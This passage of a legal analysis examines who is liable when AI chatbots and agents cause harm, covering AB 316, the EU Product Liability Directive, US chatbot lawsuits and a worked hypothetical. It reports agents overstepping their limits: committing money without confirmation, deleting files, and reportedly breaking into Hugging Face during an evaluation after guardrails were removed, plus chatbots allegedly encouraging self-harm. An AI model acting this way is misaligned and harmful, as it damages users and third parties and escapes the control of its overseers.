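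Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information on which someone reasonably relies) and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since the airline chose to put the chatbot on its site and could correct it.

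Moffatt had to show that he relied on the chatbot's answer. If the bank's agent cancels the wrong account, the customer may not have relied on anything it told her, so she would more naturally argue that the bank failed to control its system or broke its contract. A correct policy page wouldn't help the bank, because reading it couldn't have prevented the cancellation. The cancellation could also harm a flatmate who had never used the agent or accepted the bank's terms.

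The remedy is also more complicated. Air Canada could pay the difference between two fares, while the bank might have to persuade a supplier to reopen an account. Evidence is harder to obtain too. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, but an agent may act on a remote computer that the customer never sees.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, rules out an argument like Air Canada's. Yao explains that defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on its autonomous operation as a defence in itself. In the subscription example, the law covers the lab, the software firm and the bank, and also the customer if her flatmate sues her.

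The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The claimant must still prove her case, and defendants keep their other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, or arguing that someone else was partly at fault. The bank could show that the supplier closed the account because of its own billing error. The software firm could show that the customer had turned approvals off after a clear warning, or that the bank had given the agent more access than the firm recommended.

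Foreseeability will probably be the hardest issue. A developer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the sequence of actions that led to the harm. In some cases the two arguments will be nearly the same. But if holding every contract for approval would have prevented the harm, it is a weak defense that the agent arrived at the contract in an unusual way.

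AB 316 also leaves open how to divide a loss among several defendants. Each can still blame the others, and the claimant may not know which of them set the permission that led to the loss.

### Using logs to find where the agent left its task

Yao's proposal addresses this problem through the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's outputs and tool calls, its permissions and any approvals. A court would examine the particular step that caused harm and ask four questions:

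1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation?

The second question distinguishes a bad method from a new goal. Yao applies it to a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

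The log would probably show that the sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman to Davos. Yao therefore compares the agent to an independent contractor, who is hired to achieve a result and chooses how to do it. Someone who hires a contractor generally isn't liable for methods they neither controlled nor approved. On this view, Heyneman would be responsible if he had knowingly authorized the agent to make payments. Otherwise, liability could fall on the developer, tool provider or deployer that let the agent make commitments without a spending cap or confirmation.

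If nothing connects the goal to the harmful step, Yao compares the agent to an employee who has abandoned the job for their own purposes, which the law calls a frolic. The user would then not be liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect. One example is a companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm although nothing in the user's requests led to it. The questions can therefore apply to products whose declared use is conversation as well as to agents.

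One weakness of the comparison with a contractor is that a human contractor can be sued, whereas an agent can't pay damages, so the court must still choose among the companies behind it. Yao names the developer, tool provider and deployer as candidates in the Davos case without ranking them. A log could narrow the choice if it recorded who set each permission. The software firm would be the likelier choice if its default allowed unlimited spending, and the bank would be if it had raised a lower default limit.

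A log also can't resolve an ambiguous instruction. "Get me to Davos" might include paying for a sponsorship if the user is a large company, and Yao accepts that such wording can support either side. The agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence than its tool calls, because a model can act on considerations it never writes down. Courts haven't yet applied the four questions, so it is unclear how often they would lead to a definite answer.

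Under the proposal, the developer or deployer that controls the recording system would have to preserve the log in a form that reveals tampering. That party is also a likely defendant, so it has an interest in what the log contains. Yao would therefore let a court infer that missing records were unfavourable, or make the company disprove the claim. This is fair when a company chose not to record approvals, but it would be harsh on a bank whose software supplier had refused it access, so the inference should be drawn against whoever controlled the recording.

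For the household-bills agent, the software firm would keep the main log because its harness handles the tool calls and approvals. The lab would record which model version ran, and the bank would keep its settings and the customer's agreement. Organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can already do some of this by sending Cowork events to their own monitoring systems, which gives them a record that doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic.

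Logging conflicts with privacy, since a complete record of the household-bills agent's work would include messages from the customer's inbox. Google advises Spark users to delete browser and remote-computer data after sensitive sessions. Turning Spark off also deletes data from the remote browser and computer, but not the browsing data in the user's own Chrome. Deleting the data helps protect passwords but could remove evidence of a disputed purchase. To reduce the conflict, the software firm could keep approvals, tool names, amounts and recipients for as long as a customer can bring a claim, and delete the text of unrelated emails much sooner. It should also let the customer download her own copy, so that she doesn't have to ask the firm for evidence in a likely dispute with it.

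## What the declaration does in a claim for damages

A log can show which step went wrong, but the person harmed still needs a legal claim that covers her kind of loss. If a product injures her or destroys her property, she can often sue the maker even without a contract between them, but if she only loses money, she usually has to rely on a contract. The declared use mode matters to both claims because it affects what she was entitled to expect.

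### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU made that date a day earlier in a May 2026 correction, because the original wording left products launched on 9 December under neither directive.

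Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. OpenAI brought Dots to Europe at the start of December 2026, so a European customer whose dot causes damage may have to rely on the old law. That changes if OpenAI substantially modifies the product, since the new Directive then treats it as newly launched. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

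- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

An update that turns a chat assistant into an agent could easily meet both. A lab that had planned for the change in its first risk assessment could argue that it was still the same product.

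Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a customer generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the customer may have a claim against the state. National laws can differ on a few points, such as whether a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. A lab selling across the EU therefore has to check each country's law.

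The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanations that precede the articles, name AI systems as an example and include software that customers use over the internet. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A company that builds its product on a free model supplied this way may therefore be the only one a customer can sue.

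The Directive doesn't cover services as such, and it is hard to distinguish a service from software that runs on a provider's servers. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test based on who mainly uses the software, which depends on who chose it for the task, who decides when it runs, who provides its inputs and who checks its output. For example, someone driving her own car is using a product, while a taxi passenger is buying a service. The Institute considers a companion chatbot for consumers clearly a product under this test.

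An agent fits the test less well, because it may start work on a schedule and finish before anyone checks the result. But the Institute also treats a self-driving car sold to its user as a product, so autonomy alone shouldn't turn an agent into a service. The household-bills agent would probably be the software firm's product, even if the bank uses it only to provide a service. If the bank had built the agent itself, it might be liable as the manufacturer. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for a hospital authority that made a defective fluid for its own transplants, but it hasn't yet decided whether the same applies to software.

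Information isn't a product either. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful health advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute would also exempt an AI system that displays someone else's mistaken home remedy, but not one that generates the remedy. On that view, a lab can't defend a chat assistant's dangerous answer by arguing that it was only information.

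### How the declaration enters the test of defect

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use.

Foreseeable use covers more than the declared use. According to the European Union's recitals, it also includes the ordinary use that the design suggests, lawful behaviour that is easy to predict, and misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration. A narrow declaration therefore protects a lab less in a claim for damages than under the AI Act, where the intended purpose excludes foreseeable misuse.

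A declaration can raise expectations more easily than it lowers them. If a lab advertises an agent that sorts files overnight, the public can expect it not to destroy them without asking. If the lab declares a chat assistant but supplies a working connection to the customer's files, that connection is a reason to expect that people will use it on files. Declaring a product a chat assistant protects the lab best when the product has no tools.

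Warnings are also a weak defence. The recitals state that a manufacturer can't make an otherwise defective product safe by warning about it, or avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A statement in the system card that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder is useful to testers, but it doesn't excuse a design without a recovery bin.

Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A developer may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, because the Directive offers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. Experiments such as the one by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents took destructive actions, make that defence harder to use for a general tendency to delete things, though it might still succeed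 for a new kind of failure.

The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for as long as it can update the product. It can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. For an agent that runs on the manufacturer's servers, this responsibility may last as long as the service does.

The declaration can help a lab more if it supplies only the model. The injured person can sue both the integrator, as manufacturer of the product, and the lab, as manufacturer of a defective component, and can recover the full amount from either. The lab is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions. A precise declaration that the model was for conversation only, backed by consistent documentation, would help the lab prove this.

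### Proof, exclusions and covered losses

The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would often be impossible for a customer without access to the company's servers, so the Directive eases the task in several ways. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The company may also have to compile new documents from its records.

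If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A product that lacks legally required logging can fall under the same presumption. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

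These rules probably help the user of an agent more than the user of a chat assistant. An agent that erases a folder it was told to keep has obviously malfunctioned. When a chat assistant gives bad advice, a person's decision comes between the output and the harm. The European Law Institute calls such risks "intermediated" and points out that national law decides whether the causal link is close enough.

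Under Article 15, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person under the Directive, so liability caps in consumer terms have no effect on these claims. The company also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party, such as someone who wrote a prompt injection. A court may reduce the award if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by turning off approvals after a clear and specific warning.

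A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's launch. A software firm that deletes its approval records after a year could be unable to rebut a presumption.

These advantages apply only to certain losses, and only people can claim, not companies.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | Example with an agent |
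|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | It turns off the heating in a frail man's home. |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless he used it only for work | It leaves a smart oven on and starts a fire. |
| Destruction or corruption of data | Yes, unless he also used the data for work | It deletes his family photographs. |
| Leak of private data | No, though data protection law may give a claim | It forwards his medical letters to a stranger. |
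| Loss of money alone | No | It accepts an expensive phone contract. |

### Whether AI is a product in the US

US law has no single answer to whether software is a product, a question that lawsuits over chatbots have made urgent. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible property, but the European Law Institute finds that courts no longer rule out software.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas or expressions in the conversations. She declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's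 output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also allowed the claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component to proceed.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling. Other judges don't have to follow it. The ruling's distinction between design and expression is useful but hard to apply to a language model, because the same training produces both the model's tendencies and its sentences.

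*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the declared use more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son, and plead defective design, failure to warn and negligence. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and pleaded misuse and unintended use, among other defences. It pointed out that its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

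The misuse defence would be stronger if his use had been hard to foresee. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general conversational product, and distressed teenagers will predictably confide in one. OpenAI was also right to test its models on conversations about self-harm, but that testing makes it difficult to call those conversations unforeseeable. Its causation arguments don't have this weakness, since they depend on what happened in this case rather than on what the terms allowed.

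The European Law Institute's June 2026 survey includes *Raine* among its undecided examples and notes that few US suits of this kind have reached a final decision and that many have settled. According to Tech Observer, California's courts have coordinated multiple product liability claims over ChatGPT in a single proceeding, JCCP 5431. In a related case, the claimant alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in the summer of 2025. If proved, the notifications would weaken any defence that OpenAI could not have expected the danger.

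Claimants have had some success in cases over other software. In the *K.G.M.* case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failure to warn. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, pleading strict liability and negligence among other claims, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

Congress could settle the question with the AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. As introduced, it could make a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use. The developer's declaration would then directly affect who pays. A second proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, circulated as a draft from March 2026. Neither had become law when the European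 Law Institute reviewed them in June.

### What carries over from chat to agents

Judge Conway's distinction should favour people injured by agents. A tool call that deletes a file or unlocks a door is conduct, so a claimant can identify the fault as a missing approval step, an excessive permission or the lack of an undo function, without objecting to any idea the model expressed. A developer would also have more trouble presenting a deletion as protected speech.

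Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, should be a weaker defence for the same reason. It might help a lab whose product only displays a third party's post, but it is much less suited to an action that the lab's own system chose and carried out.

Causation often becomes simpler as well. If an agent turns off a patient's heating while everyone is asleep, no human decision comes between the system and the injury.

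An agent's maker can also raise the misuse defence, but it is often weaker. OpenAI could point to terms that prohibited Adam Raine's alleged use of ChatGPT. An agent's user, by contrast, has often asked for something the maker advertised, such as tidying a folder, and the agent has done it badly. The maker would have to argue that the user misused the product by giving a vague instruction or too much access, which is a poor argument if the product was sold for delegating work. The defence is more plausible when the user has disabled a safeguard or used the agent for a prohibited task.

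The chatbot cases are a less useful guide to damages for agents. Most of them allege deaths or serious psychological harm, which product liability has long covered. Agents can cause such harm too, but many of their ordinary mistakes cause only financial loss.

### When the only loss is money

Given its declared use, the household-bills agent is most likely to make mistakes such as picking the wrong tariff, missing a refund deadline or paying an invoice twice. Each causes pure economic loss, which the EU Directive excludes. The European Law Institute gives the similar example of flawed investment software that reduces someone's savings. In the US, the economic loss rule generally bars negligence and strict liability claims for purely financial loss, although the details and exceptions vary by state.

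Courts give two main reasons for treating financial loss differently from physical damage. First, physical damage usually stops at the people and things the product touches, while a financial loss can spread to customers, suppliers and lenders without an obvious limit. Second, the parties to a sale can divide financial risks in advance, through the price and the contract. The second reason is convincing when a software firm and a bank negotiate terms, but much less so when a consumer accepts a lab's terms with one click.

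As a result, a lab can declare a release to be an agent for shopping and bills and still face little product liability for the agent's most frequent failures. The declaration then matters mainly as a description of what the lab promised, and a specific promise such as "lowers your phone bill" helps a disappointed customer more than any general statement about safety.

People outside the contract have a harder time claiming damages. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a disability claim she had already settled and helped her produce a stream of baseless court filings. The insurer's loss is the cost of answering those filings. It pleaded interference with the settlement contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

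The insurer never accepted OpenAI's terms, so OpenAI can't hold it to a clause warning users not to treat ChatGPT as a lawyer. But to win a claim for interference with a contract, the insurer would normally have to show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intended to disrupt it. The woman also had to file what ChatGPT drafted. If an agent submitted the papers through the court's website, the insurer would have a better argument that OpenAI's system caused the expense, though the loss would still be purely economic.

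Companies are also unsure how far their contracts will protect them. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described a warning in Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic told investors that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents caused harm while acting for users. It also said it was uncertain about liability and its contractual protections.

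*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's October filing includes the possibility that AI systems will take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". Companies list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. A claimant could still cite it as evidence that Anthropic foresaw this type of harm, whatever responsibility its consumer terms assign to the user.

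### The suits over Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal OpenAI evaluation. Nobody had bought them as a product, and Hugging Face had accepted no terms for the test, so OpenAI's declarations about what customers should use its models for do little to settle liability. The two suits over the break-in therefore concern how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

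Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST doesn't own the computers that the agents entered, but it argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a breach of another law can count as an unlawful business practice. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access and unfair practices. LASST blames OpenAI for disabling the agents' cybersecurity guardrails and giving them tasks that they couldn't solve as intended.

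LASST also invokes California's computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists three alleged violations: entering the systems knowingly and without permission, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own.

"Knowingly" will probably be the hardest part to prove. AB 316 doesn't make an agent's apparent intentions count as an employee's knowledge. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers knew of the access or were wilfully blind to it. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

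California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit against OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he seeks an injunction, the return of money people lost and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that he wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices he is challenging.

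Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it deliberately runs experiments without some of the safeguards in its public releases. The last allegation is awkward for evaluators generally, because they sometimes have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. A court could reasonably accept that need and still require a much stronger barrier around the test.

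He also calls OpenAI's public promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI's own statements do matter to this claim, but they concern how it develops models, not whether a release is meant as a chat assistant or an agent.

OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards in its research systems.

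Neither suit is an ordinary claim for damages, and a ruling for LASST or the state might not compensate Hugging Face. If a victim sued for negligence, the central question would be whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. The facts alleged here may not raise that problem, because Bonta says simpler precautions were missing.

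### One incident under two declarations

Ana lives in Lisbon and pays €20 a month for a product that a lab launched in January 2027. She connects her photo storage and a payment account, then asks the system to free up space and deal with this month's bills. It permanently deletes 4,000 family photographs. It also pays a €900 invoice that a roofer sent her by mistake for work on a neighbour's house.

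Suppose the lab declared the product either a chat assistant with optional connections or an agent that "takes care of your files and bills". The software is identical in both cases.

**Defect.** Ana has a good claim under either declaration. The public can expect an agent for family files to ask before it deletes them, or at least to keep them in a recovery bin for a month. Declaring the product a chat assistant could even make her case easier, since people don't expect a product sold for answering questions to delete anything. The lab might reply that she chose to connect her storage, but the lab supplied the connection, and it was foreseeable that customers would use it.

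In California, she would first have to persuade the court that the system was a product. She could then argue that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The recovery bin would be strong evidence for the second argument because it is cheap and common.

The lab's terms warn users to check the system's work and back up their files. In the EU, that warning doesn't make a defective design safe. In California, it would matter more, but a notice that "answers may be wrong" doesn't tell a user that the chat assistant might erase her photographs. A notice about permanent deletion on the agent's first screen would be much more relevant.

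The EU Directive covers the photographs because they are private data. If Ana pays a specialist €350 to recover them, the lab owes her that cost. The 1985 Directive excluded property damage below €500, but the new one has no minimum. If she can restore everything from a free backup, she may have no material loss to claim. If the photographs are permanently lost, compensation for their sentimental value depends on Portuguese law.

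Under the Directive, she could not claim for photographs that she also used professionally, for example to advertise a guesthouse. Mixed use would not bar a claim for property such as a camera.

US courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damage to property, a difficulty that the EU has resolved. If the California court decides that the lost photographs don't count, the economic loss rule may defeat the product claim.

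The €900 is a pure economic loss in both places. The deleted photographs and the invoice came from the same request, but Ana can't use the loss of the photographs to bring the invoice under the Directive.

The declaration makes a real difference to a contract claim over the invoice. Under EU consumer law, a digital service is assessed partly against the seller's description and public statements. If the lab promised that the service would take care of bills, Ana has a strong argument that paying someone else's bill was a breach. If the lab declared a chat assistant, she has to rely on whatever the lab wrote about the payment connection. She could claim a price reduction under EU rules, but damages would depend on Portuguese law. The lab's cap on liability might be unenforceable as an unfair consumer term.

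A customer in California would make the same argument about the lab's promise. But if the terms cap liability at 12 months' fees and the court enforces the cap, she would receive at most the equivalent of €240.

**Likely payer.** Ana should begin with the roofer, who received money she didn't owe and would normally have to return it. Her bank may have to refund a payment she didn't authorise, but it will argue that she gave the system access to her account. The lab becomes the main target only if the roofer can't pay or the invoice came from a fraudster who has disappeared.

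| Loss | Declared a chat assistant | Declared an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, EU | The lab pays for recovery | The lab pays for recovery |
| Photographs, California | Uncertain, and Ana may bear the loss | Uncertain, with a clearer promise to rely on |
| Invoice, EU | The roofer, or else probably Ana unless the lab described the payment function clearly | The roofer, or else the lab for breach of contract |
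| Invoice, California | The roofer, or else mostly Ana | The roofer, or else the lab up to its cap and Ana for the rest |

The result changes if the product has no tools. Suppose the chat assistant tells Ana that the folder contains only duplicates and that the invoice is hers, and she deletes the folder and makes the payment herself. In the EU, she could still bring a product claim for the lost photographs, because the system generated the false statement. But the lab would argue that her own decision caused the loss and that she could have opened the folder first. A court might then reduce her award or reject the claim.

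The declaration's effect changes again if the lab supplied only a conversational model and an integrator added the connections. Ana would then sue the integrator as the product's manufacturer, and the lab's declaration would matter mostly in the dispute between the two companies. If the integrator gave the system permanent deletion rights when a recovery bin was available, the lab could blame the integrator's design. If the model mistook wedding pictures for duplicates, the integrator could reply that the model would have made the same error in conversation, the use the lab declared.
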